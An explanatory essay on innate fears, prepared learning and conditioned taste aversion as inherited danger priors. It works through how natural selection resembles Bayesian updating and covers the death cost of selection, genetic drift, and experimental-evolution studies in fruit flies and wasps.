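# Innate fears, prepared learning and one-trial aversion as inherited danger priors

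## Why some dangers cannot be learned by trial and error

Animals avoid many dangers they have never met, and they learn to avoid others unusually fast or after a single bad event. Biologists and psychologists study these abilities under names such as innate fear, prepared learning and taste aversion. Each can serve as a danger prior, an inherited bias to treat a cue as dangerous before any harmful experience with it, or to learn quickly that it is dangerous.

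A young goat at the edge of a cliff shows why such a bias is useful. In trial and error, an animal acts, something good or bad follows, and it adjusts what it does next time. The goat could learn about falling this way only by stepping over the edge, which would kill it. Steps that stop short of the edge are safe and teach it nothing about the drop. The psychologist Fanselow (2018) argues similarly in *The role of learning in threat imminence and defensive behaviors* that an animal that tries an ineffective defence against a predator will probably leave no more offspring, so evolution could not have left defence to trial and error.

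### Traps

Computer scientists who study learning machines use the word "trap" for a state from which the learner cannot recover, such as the bottom of a cliff, so nothing it learns there helps it. *TW-CRL* (2025), a paper on training artificial agents, formally defines a trap state as one that is not a goal and from which every action leads to another trap state. A robot that has to push an object around a table enters a trap if it pushes the object off. Such traps are usually unlabeled, and the learner receives no penalty for entering one.

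Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, uses a small example to explain why no learning rule can guarantee that it will avoid traps in every world. A learner has two actions, *a* and *b*. Action *a* earns a reward of 1 each time, while action *b* moves the learner to a state where it earns 0 forever. A second world is identical except that *a* and *b* have swapped roles. Before its first move, the learner has seen nothing that distinguishes the two worlds. Starting with *a* traps it in the second world, and starting with *b* traps it in the first. The first move reveals which world the learner is in, but if the move was wrong, the learner can no longer escape. In at least one of the two worlds, the learner's regret, the gap between what it earns and what an optimal agent would have earned, grows in proportion to time.

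Much of the theory of machine learning avoids this difficulty by assuming either that the world has no traps or that the learner returns to the start after each episode. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, observe that most algorithms with formal guarantees essentially rely on trying all possible behaviours. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, studied what such exploration leads to without resets. They showed that if an agent explores enough to become optimal eventually in any computable environment, and its actual environment does not offer near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 it will either be destroyed or lose the ability to bring about its own destruction. Under their definition, an agent in a trap still counts as acting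 optimally, because it can do no better there.

Animals do not explore in this way, so something must narrow what they try before they have evidence of their own. Near misses cannot always do this, because an animal may survive an attack without learning from it. *Improving the success of reinforcement programs* describes captive-bred European hamsters that faced a model fox, which attacked and touched them repeatedly in ways that would have killed them in the wild. Hamsters that stayed in their standard cages between two such tests showed no significant change in behaviour from the first to the second. They probably did perceive a danger, because they had reacted to the model from the start by exploring less, using the shelter more or attacking it.

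### Priors and updating

Kosoy concludes that a learner can avoid traps only with knowledge from outside its own trials, which it must already have or get from an adviser. In Bayesian statistics, a prior is the probability that a learner assigns to a claim before seeing new evidence. Bayes's rule combines the prior with the evidence to give an updated probability.

Suppose two young animals see an unfamiliar long, thin creature, and an older companion freezes. If companions freeze at 90 per cent of dangerous creatures and 10 per cent of harmless ones, seeing one freeze multiplies the odds of danger by nine. The first animal starts with a 1 per cent probability that creatures of this shape are dangerous, or odds of 1 to 99, and ends at 9 to 99, or about 8 per cent. The second starts at 50 per cent, or odds of 1 to 1, and ends at 9 to 1, or 90 per cent. Neither animal had to be bitten to learn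 from the observation, but only the second now judges the creature to be probably dangerous.

An animal that reacts strongly to one shape and weakly to another behaves as if it had assigned each a different probability of danger, though it doesn't have to calculate anything. Natural selection can set these initial biases, because animals whose biases fit the local dangers leave more descendants. This process mathematically resembles Bayes's rule.

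### Four inherited designs

Danger priors differ in how much they leave to experience. An unlearned alarm leaves the least, because it produces an unlearned fear, which is a defensive response to a cue in an animal with no experience of that cue or its consequences. *Drosophila increase exploration after visually detecting predators* gives the example of adult crickets with no experience of bearded dragons, a kind of insect-eating lizard. When one is present, the crickets immediately seek shelter in the covered arms of a maze. When they face a mock predator, they freeze and then escape, so the response already varies with the threat.

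Other fears must be learned, but a little experience is enough if the cue is suitable. Fanselow describes experiments by the psychologist Susan Mineka on rhesus monkeys. Laboratory-born monkeys showed no fear of snakes until they watched another monkey react fearfully to one, but videos edited to show a monkey reacting the same way to a flower taught them little. This is prepared learning, which is learning that is faster or more lasting for some pairings of cue and outcome than for others because of the species' evolutionary history. In many prey species, a single conditioning event is enough for an animal to learn to recognize a new predator. *The effect of turbidity on recognition and generalization of predators and non-predators* points out that such fast learners must also have frequent opportunities to learn to fear harmless species, which wastes time and energy.

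An animal can be wary of novelty without recognising particular dangers. Hesitating before any unfamiliar food or object gives it some protection even against poisons its ancestors never encountered, though it also misses some meals. In *Don't You Know That I'm Toxic?*, Thompson and Portugal studied how wild birds respond to new prey with warning colours. They name dietary conservatism, a persistent reluctance to eat unfamiliar food, among the traits that probably influence the birds' choices. This is weak support, because they leave measuring the influence of such traits to future studies and attribute the avoidance mainly to harmful experience and recognition of the warning signal.

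An animal often survives a small dose of poison, so learning can also protect it, provided it learns from that one dose. The psychologist Seligman (1980) describes his own case in *This Week's Citation Classic*. One evening in 1966 he ate filet mignon with sauce béarnaise, one of his favourite foods, and about six hours later he began to vomit. The sauce tasted foul to him from then on, and the aversion had lasted 13 years when he wrote about it. One-trial learning is a lasting change in behaviour after a single pairing of cue and outcome. When the cue is a taste or flavour and the outcome is illness, the result is a conditioned taste aversion.

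### Conditioning and preparedness

Seligman's aversion looks at first like classical conditioning, the form of learning Ivan Pavlov made famous. Pavlov's dogs heard a metronome and then received food, and after repeated pairings they salivated at the sound. The food is the unconditioned stimulus, an event that matters in itself, and the metronome is the conditioned stimulus, a cue that is neutral at first. Salivation at the food is the unconditioned response, and salivation at the sound is the conditioned response. In Seligman's case, the sauce was the conditioned stimulus and the illness was the unconditioned stimulus.

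A conditioned response usually declines when the cue appears repeatedly without the outcome. Psychologists call this decline extinction, and it is the basis of therapies that expose patients to what they fear. Avoidance can interfere with extinction. *Avoidance learning* (Krypotos, Effting and colleagues, 2015) reviews an experiment in which dogs learned to jump a barrier at the sound of a buzzer that had accompanied shocks. The dogs kept jumping even after the experimenters had permanently switched off the shock device. One explanation is that a dog that always jumps never finds out what would happen if it stayed. Similarly, an animal that keeps away from cliffs never finds out whether its caution is justified, so the caution will persist either way.

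The learning theory Seligman had been taught assumed that animals can associate any two events about equally well, but his experience with the dinner did not fit. He fell ill six hours after eating the sauce, a far longer delay than any he knew of in laboratory conditioning. He developed an aversion to the sauce but not to the steak or the white plates. The aversion did not extinguish, even after he learned that a stomach flu was going around and that the sauce had not made him ill. This was only one anecdote, but within weeks John Garcia published experiments that showed the same selectivity in rats.

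In a 1970 article, Seligman placed all associations on a continuum. Animals acquire prepared associations readily, unprepared ones with ordinary training, and contraprepared ones with great difficulty or not at all. A dog that learns to connect a metronome with food after repeated pairings has formed an unprepared association, in the middle of the continuum. The abstract of the Spanish edition, *Sobre la generalidad de las leyes del aprendizaje*, gives examples from both ends.

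| Type of learning | Prepared | Contraprepared |
|---|---|---|
| Associating a cue with an outcome | Rats: taste with illness, even after long delays | Rats: taste with electric shock |
| Acting for a reward or to escape | Pigeons: pecking a key when grain follows, even if the pecking does not produce the grain | Cats: licking themselves to escape; dogs: yawning for food |
| Acting to avoid shock | Responses from the natural defensive repertoire | Responses from the appetitive repertoire, such as those used in feeding |

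### Bolles's argument about prey

In *Species-specific defense reactions and avoidance learning* (1970), the psychologist Robert Bolles argued that an animal's first encounter with a predator may be its last, so its defence has to work the first time. He was objecting to a fable, long repeated by learning theorists, about a little animal in the forest that learns to avoid its enemies. He concluded that prey must have species-specific defence reactions, such as fleeing, freezing and fighting, and that fear limits an animal's behaviour to this small set.

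The theory predicts that any avoidance response an animal learns quickly is one of these reactions. Rats fit the prediction. They learn to avoid a shock much more quickly when they have to run than when they have to move their tails, and much more quickly when they have to run on a wheel than when they have to rear up on it. The prediction would be circular if learning speed were the only evidence that a response is a natural defence, but rats also run from predators in the wild. Krypotos and colleagues point out two limits of the theory. Fear comes in degrees, and the theory does not specify how much is needed to restrict an animal to these reactions. Rats also learn more quickly to press a bar when this gives them access to a safe place than when it only cancels the shock, which is hard to explain if reward plays no part.

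Bolles's argument is about what an animal does once it is afraid. The animal must also recognise the danger, and a rat could inherit the ability to freeze but learn what to freeze at.

### What "innate" can mean

Writers use the word "innate" for traits that are present at birth, for traits that develop without relevant experience, and for an inherited readiness to learn. A trait can fit one of these descriptions but not another. *Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) gives the example of ducklings, which hatch with a preference for the calls of their own species that depends on calls they heard inside the egg. Conversely, children who gained sight between the ages of 8 and 16, after early blindness, were susceptible to two classic visual illusions as soon as they could see. Their susceptibility needed no visual experience, although nobody could have observed it at birth.

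When an animal is ready to learn a fear quickly, the fear can be mistaken for an unlearned response. Fanselow calls this error the "myth of the first time". Rats freeze after their first electric shock, and researchers long thought this was an unconditioned response to the shock. But a rat shocked the moment it enters the box does not freeze. It needs some time in the box first, because it fears the box, which it has learned to associate with the shock in a single trial. Similarly, a rat meeting a cat for the first time does not freeze if they enter the chamber together.

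Fanselow infers that natural selection mostly supplied a fast circuit for learning fear, because a genome would need far more information to specify every predator in all its variations. He also cites experiments in which a motorised Lego robot surged at foraging rats. The rats defended themselves at the first encounter, although none of their ancestors could have been selected to recognise a robot. The experiments do not settle the matter, because an unlearned alarm at anything large that rushes forward would protect a rat equally well. Krypotos and colleagues also report that mice and deer avoid places that smell of chemicals from predators' urine, even without any experience of the predator. Fast fear learning and unlearned fear probably both exist, and researchers have to establish case by case which one an animal is using.

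### When a bias deserves the name of prior

Calling these traits priors is an interpretation, because researchers observe freezing, hiding and refusal of food, not probabilities. The interpretation is useful only if evidence could show it to be wrong. It predicts that the bias should be stronger for cues that regularly preceded harm to the animal's ancestors than for cues that did not.

Lotem and Halpern (2025), in *Evolution of diverse (and advanced) cognitive abilities through adaptive fine-tuning*, use a simple model of memory to explain why learning has to match how often events happen. A memory gains 1 unit of strength each time the animal meets a cue, loses 0.1 units per minute, and becomes permanent at 4 units. A cue that appears every five minutes becomes permanent in 30 to 40 minutes, but one that appears once an hour never does, because each trace fades before the next one arrives.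 With these settings an animal would never remember a rare predator, while settings that made every memory permanent immediately would fill its memory with coincidences. The settings therefore have to evolve to suit the frequency of events and to give dangerous events more weight.

Not every bias in learning reflects such tuning. Rats associate shock with tones more readily than with lights, and Fanselow attributes this at least partly to how the senses connect to the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. That wiring might be the physical form of a prior, or it might have arisen for unrelated reasons. Describing the circuit cannot show which is true, but comparing the bias with ancestral dangers could.

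In the most direct test so far, *Experimental evolution of prepared learning*, Dunlap and Stephens (2014) controlled which cue was reliable for successive generations of fruit flies. They kept populations in environments where either odour or colour was the more reliable guide to an unpleasant taste. After 40 generations, the flies had become better at learning about whichever cue had been reliable for their ancestors. Dunlap told UMSL (2014), the news service of the University of Missouri–St. Louis, that the key variable in the model was how reliably stimulus, action and consequence go together. The experiment shows that selection can produce the predicted bias in learning, although a bad taste is a much milder penalty than death.

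Nobody can repeat the experiment with primates and snakes, so the evidence for that case must come from comparing species and populations that faced different dangers. Seligman hoped his 1970 article would prompt researchers to compare associations across species, niches and stimuli. Ten years later he considered the article a failure. More than 300 publications had cited it, but the research that followed concentrated on what species have in common.

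## How differences in survival become an inherited prior

The replicator equation, a standard model in evolutionary biology, describes how each inherited variant's share of a population changes from one generation to the next. It shows exactly how natural selection resembles Bayes's rule.

### The replicator equation and Bayes's rule

Suppose a population contains several inherited variants, such as bold animals and wary ones. The fitness of a variant is the average number of descendants that each of its members leaves in the next generation. The discrete replicator equation gives each variant's share of that generation:

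new share = old share × fitness of the variant ÷ mean fitness of the population

Written in the same way, Bayes's rule is:

new probability = old probability × likelihood ÷ overall probability of the evidence

The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, independently pointed out that the two equations match term by term. Shalizi recalls in his blog post *Bayes < Darwin-Wallace* (2009) that the idea came from a talk about combining many predictive models, in which each model's weight fell exponentially with its errors. He realised that a very large population of competing solutions would behave the same way if solutions that made more errors left fewer descendants.

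For a worked example, suppose that the animals reproduce asexually and that offspring always copy their parent. In each generation a danger kills 2 per cent of bold animals and 1 per cent of wary ones before they breed, and all survivors have equally many young. Fitness is then proportional to the survival rate, 98 per cent for the bold and 99 per cent for the wary. If the wary start as 1 per cent of the population, the first generation looks like this:

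| Bayes's rule | Replicator equation | Value for the wary variant |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability | Share before selection | 1% |
| Likelihood | Survival rate of the variant | 99% |
| Overall probability of the evidence | Mean survival rate | 98.01% |
| Updated probability | Share after selection | 1.0101% |

The change in each generation is tiny, but it compounds. It is easiest to follow in the odds, the number of wary animals for each bold one, because the mean survival rate then cancels out. Each generation multiplies the odds by 0.99 ÷ 0.98, or about 1.0102, so the selection coefficient, the proportional difference in fitness between the variants, is about 1 per cent. For wary animals to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population, the odds must rise from 1/99 to 99, a 9,801-fold increase. This takes about 905 generations, which is the natural logarithm of 9,801 (9.190) divided by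 that of 0.99 ÷ 0.98 (0.01015).

Each generation therefore counts as very weak evidence. In the earlier example of two young animals and an unfamiliar creature, seeing a companion freeze multiplied the odds of danger by nine. Selection in this population takes about 216 generations to multiply the odds of wariness by the same factor.

The counterpart of a probability here is a variant's share of the whole population. Akyıldız (2017), in *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics*, interprets this share as the probability that a single individual belongs to the variant. A newborn picked at random after 905 generations has a 99 per cent chance of being wary, but it carries only one variant and has no information about the others. What it inherits may itself be a starting point for learning. Suppose animals with the bold variant start life treating long, thin creatures as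 1 per cent likely to be dangerous, and those with the wary variant start at 50 per cent. Selection changes how many animals start from each figure, and each animal's own experience then changes its estimate.

### The price in deaths

Selection shapes an inherited prior through deaths. Suppose that *N* young start each generation, and that the danger kills 1 per cent of wary animals and 2 per cent of bold ones. In each generation, the danger then kills 0.01 × *N* × (the share of animals that are bold) more than it would if all were wary. Over the 905 generations, these excess deaths total about 4.5 times *N*, on top of the roughly 9 times *N* that would have died even if every animal had been wary throughout.

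The growth of the wary share explains this total and gives a close estimate of it. While almost every animal is bold, the wary share grows by about 1 per cent in a generation, and the excess deaths amount to about 1 per cent of the population. When half of the animals are bold, both figures are about 0.5 per cent. The proportional growth of the wary share is therefore always close to the fraction of the population that dies in excess. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) gives the corresponding rule for continuous time, in which the logarithm of a variant's share changes at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness. In the example the wary share grows 99-fold, and the natural logarithm of 99 is about 4.6, so the excess deaths add up to about 4.6 times the population.

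The strength of the danger hardly enters into this calculation. A weaker danger kills fewer animals in each generation but takes more generations to replace the bold variant:

| Deaths among bold and wary animals per generation | Generations for the wary to go from 1% to 99% | Excess deaths, as a multiple of *N* |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 10% | about 78 | about 4 |
| 2% and 1% | about 905 | about 4.5 |
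| 0.2% and 0.1% | about 9,200 | about 4.6 |

The British geneticist J. B. S. Haldane reached this conclusion in 1957 in *The Cost of Natural Selection*. He calculated that unless selection is very intense, the number of deaths needed to replace one gene with another does not depend on the strength of selection. This number is often about 30 times the number of organisms in a generation. His figure is higher than 4.5 partly because new variants usually start out much rarer than 1 per cent. A wary variant that began as one animal in a million would require about 13.6 times *N* deaths. Haldane also considered species with two copies of each gene, where one copy can shelter the other from selection by hiding its effect. Shalizi notes that Haldane measured the intensity of selection by the logarithm of the growth in the favoured type's share, the same quantity as the 4.6 in the example.

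The excess deaths need not shrink the population, because many species produce far more young than their habitat can feed, and some of the animals that the danger kills would otherwise have starved. Still, by this rough calculation, a population acquires a danger prior only by losing, over time, several times as many animals as are alive in any one generation.

### Where the analogy breaks down

Harper and Shalizi both describe Bayes's rule as a special case of the replicator equation, which also covers cases where a variant's fitness depends on how common the other variants are. Bayes's rule has no equivalent of this dependence, because the likelihood of a hypothesis is unaffected by how probable the other hypotheses are. For example, a bold animal in a mostly wary herd might feed in safety while the others keep watch. The advantage of wariness would then shrink as it spread, and the two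 variants could coexist indefinitely.

Selection also favours biases that increase survival and reproduction, whether or not they are accurate. Suppose that the wary animals in the example raise 1 per cent fewer young because they spend time hiding. They judge the danger as well as before, but raising fewer young cancels almost all of the benefit of their caution, and they would now need about 90,000 generations to go from 1 to 99 per cent of the population. A bias that greatly exaggerates a danger can still spread if it does little harm to survival and reproduction.

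Deaths change the variants' shares only if some variants die at a higher rate than others. A drought that killed half of the bold animals and half of the wary ones would leave the shares unchanged. A danger that kills every animal it reaches can still shape what later generations inherit, but only if some variants encounter it less often than others. *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) gives a formula for this effect. Without mutation, average fitness rises in each generation by the variance in fitness divided by mean fitness. In the example, the variance is greatest when half of the animals are wary. Average survival then rises from 98.5 to about 98.5025 per cent in one generation. At the start, when one animal in a hundred is wary, the rise is about 25 times smaller.

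The equation covers the retention of successful variants but not the blind variation that produces them, so Shalizi describes it as a model of half of what Darwin and Wallace proposed. Mutation also changes the outcome. If one in every 10,000 young of wary parents is bold because of a mutation, the bold variant settles at about 1 per cent of the population, where new bold animals appear as fast as the danger removes them. A Bayesian learner that kept receiving the same evidence would instead become ever more certain. Iacovacci credits Akyıldız with showing that the replicator equation with mutation is not a Bayesian update. It corresponds to the step in which a forecaster, tracking something that changes between observations, predicts its next state.

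Iacovacci adds that the analogy assumes an infinite population, without the random drift that can swamp weak selection in a small one. He proposes treating each mutation as a natural experiment instead. The parent is the control, the mutant offspring receives the treatment, and the difference in their fitness is the causal effect of the mutation. Point mutations, which change a single letter of the genetic code, occur more or less regardless of whether they help or harm, so they resemble the random assignment of patients in a clinical trial. This avoids treating evolution as a learner, but Iacovacci develops it only for asexual organisms with one copy of each gene in an unchanging environment. As in the Bayesian version, a difference of one death in a hundred would show only after many animals had lived and died, since a single parent and offspring would reveal almost nothing about it.

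These objections limit what "prior" can mean for an animal. An inherited bias reflects which variants left more descendants under past conditions. It matches the true probability of danger only to the extent that accuracy helped those variants leave more descendants.

### Breeding better learners

The calculation shows what selection would do to inherited differences in wariness, but not whether real animals inherit such differences in how they learn. The deaths that shaped wild species left few records, and it is easy to invent an ancestral danger to explain a bias after the fact. Aimee Dunlap told UMSL that earlier explanations of prepared learning had been "nothing more than Monday morning quarterbacking", meaning judgment in hindsight.

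One remedy is experimental evolution, in which researchers design an environment and let a population breed in it for many generations. Burnham, Dunlap and Stephens (2015), in *Experimental Evolution and Economics*, contrast it with artificial selection, in which people choose the parents. To study beak size in seed-eating birds, a researcher using artificial selection would breed from the birds with the largest beaks. A researcher using experimental evolution would give some populations large seeds and others small ones, then see whether their beaks diverged. Only experimental evolution tests whether seed size could have caused differences in beak size in nature.

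In 2002, Frederic Mery and Tadeusz Kawecki used experimental evolution to produce fruit flies that learned better. In each of 51 generations, they gave female flies pineapple and orange media on which to lay eggs, one of which contained bitter quinine. The flies later chose between the same media without quinine, and the experimenters ensured that flies that still avoided the previously bitter medium would leave more offspring. The quinine was in pineapple in odd-numbered generations and in orange in even-numbered ones, so learning helped in every generation, while an inherited dislike of pineapple would have helped in one and harmed in the next.

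From about the fifteenth generation, the evolved flies clearly avoided the medium that had been bitter hours earlier. The share of eggs they laid on bitter medium had stayed at about 2 per cent since the first generation, so they had not simply become better at tasting quinine. The improvement also appeared with media that the flies had never met before, which means Mery and Kawecki had bred better general learners rather than flies prepared to learn about pineapple and orange.

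### Breeding prepared learners

Dunlap and Stephens based their 2014 experiment on a model of when prepared learning should be beneficial. A fly choosing at random between two egg-laying sites, one of which is bad for its eggs, is right half the time. If it instead avoids whichever cue it has previously met together with quinine, it is right as often as that cue correctly indicates the bad site. This doubles its success if the cue is always correct, but makes no difference if the cue is correct only half the time.

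Learning from the unreliable cue would even be harmful if learning itself has disadvantages, and there is evidence that it does. Burnham and colleagues cite a later experiment by Mery and Kawecki in which flies bred to learn better competed less successfully for survival against other flies. Selection should therefore strengthen learning about reliable cues and weaken learning about unreliable ones.

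The egg-laying sites in the experiment differed in colour and odour, and quinine marked the site where eggs would not survive. *"Prepared learning" in bats* (2016), a blog post by a bat researcher, describes the four environments in which the flies evolved. In the first, colour always indicated the quinine and odour was half as reliable. In the second, odour always indicated it and colour was half as reliable. In the third, both cues were reliable, and in the fourth, neither was. If "half as reliable" means right half the time, the unreliable cue carried no information, because there were only two sites.

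After 40 generations, flies from populations in which odour had been reliable and colour unreliable had become more sensitive to pairings of quinine with odour and less sensitive to pairings of quinine with colour. The weaker response to colour pairings matters because a general improvement in learning, like the one in Mery and Kawecki's flies, would have strengthened both associations. The results from the other three environments also fitted the model.

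Forty generations is far fewer than the 905 in the worked example, but selection in the laboratory was much stronger. A fly that always followed a perfectly reliable cue would have twice as many surviving eggs as a fly that guessed. If offspring inherited this behaviour exactly, flies that followed the cue would go from 1 to 99 per cent of a population in about 13 generations. Real flies learn imperfectly and inherit a mixture of genes from two parents, so their populations should change more slowly. In the wild, a danger that halved the number of offspring of every animal without the right bias would be an extreme case.

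The experiment covers only part of what a danger prior may contain. The flies disliked quinine from the start, and selection changed which cues they connected with its bitter taste. The experiment did not show how the taste became unpleasant. Forty generations also leave little time for new mutations, so selection probably acted mostly on existing genetic variation. Burnham and colleagues note that such experiments are hard to run for even 100 generations with sexually reproducing animals. By comparison, they estimate that about 145,000 generations separate living people from Lucy, an early human relative who lived some 3 million years ago.

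Research suggests that an evolved preference can also affect what an animal learns from a new experience. Lee (2022), in *The Effects of Overshadowing in Drosophila melanogaster with Experimentally Evolved Preference*, studied flies whose ancestors had evolved preferences for particular egg-laying media. Lee used a taste-aversion task to test for overshadowing, in which an animal that meets two cues together learns less about one because the other is more noticeable. The flies' evolutionary history affected the result of this task.

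Dunlap's laboratory lost its evolved fly populations when the pandemic shut it down, according to Cognition on the Wing's page *experimental evolution of cognition*. Researchers may have to breed new flies to continue this work.

### Why selection on learning can fail

Selection on learning does not always succeed. In *Directional selection failed to produce changes in olfactory Y-maze learning and memory*, Hamlin, Baumann and colleagues (2025) tried to breed fruit flies that were better at connecting an odour with sugar. They trained hungry flies with two odours, only one of which came with sugar, then let them climb into one of two arms of a small maze. Flies that chose the arm with the sugar odour took the test again four hours after training, and only those that chose correctly again could breed.

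After ten generations, the selected flies were no better than the unselected controls. In the immediate test, they chose correctly 52.2 per cent of the time in the fourth generation and 52.1 per cent in the tenth. In the delayed test, their score rose from 47.3 to 54.2 per cent. The controls scored 58.7 per cent in the tenth generation, but the difference between the groups was not significant.

A fly that chooses at random is right half the time, so many of the flies that qualified to breed had probably just been lucky. Hamlin and colleagues estimated that genetic differences accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation among the flies in learning and 10 per cent in memory. For climbing out of the starting chamber, which a fly had to do before it could choose, the figure was 61 per cent in the first test and about 31 per cent in the second. Climbing did change under selection. Selective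 breeding acts on whatever inherited differences decide which animals reproduce, and these may have little to do with the ability the researchers meant to select for.

The same procedure can work when the animals' choices reveal more about their abilities. Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues (2018), in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, describe an experiment with parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in the pupae of other insects. Females found hosts on either a yellow or a blue background. A day later they entered a tube with one yellow and one blue end, and the researchers bred the next generation only from those that went to the colour where they had found hosts. Within ten generations, learning had improved in all four selected lines, while the four control lines showed no consistent change.

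The wasps' improvement extended to other cues and rewards, so selection on colour learning alone had produced better general learners. Dunlap and Stephens's flies, by contrast, evolved selective learning in an environment where one cue was more reliable than the other. The two experiments used different species and tasks, but the comparison suggests that prepared learning evolves when some cues are more reliable than others, and that strong selection for learning is not enough to produce it.

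Hamlin and colleagues used a reward, a different task and fewer generations than the fly experiments with quinine, so their result does not contradict those experiments. But it exposes an assumption in the worked example, that every wary parent had wary young. If a difference in behaviour comes mostly from luck or upbringing, the survivors will pass on very little of it, however many animals the danger kills.

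### Whether parents can pass on what they have learned

Selection is slow because nothing an animal learns changes the genes it passes on. If parents could pass on a learned aversion directly, their young would be prepared for a danger after a single generation, without the deaths that selection requires. Some researchers claim to have found this kind of inheritance, but the evidence is disputed.

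In 2014 Brian Dias and Kerry Ressler reported that male mice could pass on a sensitivity to an odour. They paired the smell of acetophenone, a sweet-smelling chemical, with mild foot shocks. The males' offspring and grand-offspring, conceived after the training, startled more strongly at a noise when the odour was present, although they had never smelled it before. They also had more of the nerve cells that detect acetophenone. Dias and Ressler found a chemical difference in the fathers' sperm, at the gene for the relevant odour receptor, which might carry the effect without a change in the DNA sequence. The psychologist Gregory Francis objected that the results were too consistently positive. With so few animals in each experiment, some of the tests should have failed by chance even if the effect was real. It also remains unclear how information about a smell would get from the brain to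 the sperm.

Researchers disagree about whether a finding in the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* can be replicated. The worms are initially attracted to *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*, a bacterium that can kill them, and learn to avoid it after exposure. In 2019 Rebecca Moore, Rachel Kaletsky and Coleen Murphy reported that four generations of descendants also avoided it without being exposed themselves. Craig Hunter's group at Harvard tried to repeat this and found avoidance in the trained worms and their offspring, but not in the grand-offspring. The distinction matters because the offspring are already inside the trained mother as eggs or embryos, so the bacteria might affect them directly. Murphy's group attributed the failure to differences in method. Andrés Vidal-Gadea's group at Illinois State University then followed Murphy's protocol and reported avoidance in the grand-offspring. The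 effect may therefore be real but depend on details of the procedure that researchers have not yet identified.

Even if both claims are correct, this kind of inheritance could not replace selection. In the worms, the avoidance disappears after four generations, so it could protect descendants during a short outbreak but not from a danger that returns after fifty generations. A parent can also pass on what it learned only if it survives the encounter and then reproduces.

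## Which dangers natural selection can encode

Learned aversions that pass from parent to young seem to last a few generations at most, so a lasting danger prior depends on selection among inherited variants. Selection can produce such a prior only under six conditions. The water flea *Daphnia*, a small crustacean, meets all six in ponds with plenty of fish.

Natural selection can encode a danger only if the danger recurs across generations and a perceptible cue precedes the harm. Fish hunt *Daphnia* in every generation, so selection favours the same genetic variants each time, whereas a danger that strikes once changes how common variants are only once. Fish also release chemicals called kairomones into the water, which *Daphnia* can detect before a fish is close. Radon, a radioactive gas that causes lung cancer, has no smell or colour, so people could not have evolved an aversion to the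 gas itself, however many people it killed.

Natural selection can encode a warning about a danger only if some response reduces that danger. *Daphnia*, for example, can avoid fish by spending the day in deep, dark water, where fish cannot see them well, and rising to feed at night. Individuals must also have inherited differences that affect how well they survive. Hamlin and colleagues' fruit flies did not become better learners under selection, probably because too little of the variation among them was genetic.

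Natural selection can encode a danger only if some animals survive and breed, since only they pass anything on. Caution must also do more good than harm. A *Daphnia* that hides in deep water grows more slowly because the water is cold and usually contains less food. *What Need for Speed* points out that retreating into a refuge similarly interrupts lizards' feeding and their control of body temperature.

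### Random drift

If the advantage of caution is very small, chance can decide whether it spreads. Some animals die in storms or never find a mate, regardless of which variants they carry, so each variant's share of the population changes a little at random in every generation. This random drift is stronger in small populations, just as the share of heads varies more in ten coin tosses than in ten thousand.

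The strength of drift depends on the effective population size, *Ne*, which is the size of an idealised population, with constant numbers and random mating, that would drift as much as the real one. It is usually smaller than the number of animals alive, because some leave no young and population crashes have a lasting effect. A population that numbers 10,000 for nine generations and 100 in the tenth drifts about as much as a constant population of 917.

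Drift will usually determine which variant of a gene survives if the selection coefficient, *s*, is smaller than roughly 1/(2*Ne*), where *Ne* is the effective population size. In animals with two copies of each gene, drift takes very roughly 2*Ne* generations to eliminate one of two equally common variants. Selection takes about 1/*s* generations to multiply the odds of an advantageous variant by 2.7, which is longer than drift takes when *s* is below this threshold.

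In a population with an effective size of 5,000, for example, the threshold is 0.01 per cent. Suppose that half of the gene copies are a variant that makes its carriers warier. Drift typically moves this share up or down by about 0.5 percentage points in a generation. A 1 per cent advantage moves it by only 0.25 points, but always upwards, so the total effect of selection matches that of drift after four generations and then exceeds it. With an advantage of 0.01 per cent, matching drift would take 40,000 generations, and by then drift would almost certainly have eliminated one of the variants.

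A new mutation is even more exposed to chance because it starts as a single copy. According to a formula by the geneticist Motoo Kimura, a mutation with no effect on fitness has 1 chance in 10,000 of taking over this population. An advantage of 0.01 per cent raises this to about 2.3 chances in 10,000. An advantage of 1 per cent raises it to about 198, so even a clearly useful mutation disappears about 98 times in 100.

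Larger populations can acquire priors against weaker dangers. Chaturvedi, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Extensive standing genetic variation from a small number of founders*, estimated an effective size of about 1.66 million for the *Daphnia* in one Belgian pond, so the threshold there would be about 0.00003 per cent.

### Rare and universally fatal disasters

Natural selection can fail to encode a prior for a rare disaster even in a population so large that drift hardly matters. Suppose that a disaster strikes once in 1,000 generations, and that wary animals then leave 1 per cent more descendants than bold ones. But caution takes time, so wary animals raise 0.01 per cent fewer young in every generation. Over 1,000 generations this loss adds up to about 10 per cent, roughly ten times the gain.

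More exactly, the effects multiply. One disaster multiplies the odds of wariness by 1.01, while 1,000 generations of caution multiply them by 0.9999 to the power of 1,000, or about 0.905. The product is about 0.914, so wariness becomes rarer despite the disaster. Changing the frequency or severity of the disaster can reverse the result:

| Generations between disasters | Extra descendants of wary animals in a disaster | Odds of wariness after 1,000 generations |
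|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.91 times the starting odds |
| 100 | 1% | almost unchanged |
| 10 | 1% | 2.4 times the starting odds |
| 1,000 | 80% | 1.6 times the starting odds |

In the last row, the disaster kills half of the bold animals and a tenth of the wary ones. Selection can therefore prepare animals for very rare events, but only if caution helps a lot when they happen or does almost no harm the rest of the time. Even if caution did no harm, a 1 per cent advantage once in 1,000 generations would average 0.001 per cent per generation, which is too small to outweigh genetic drift in any population with an effective size under 50,000.

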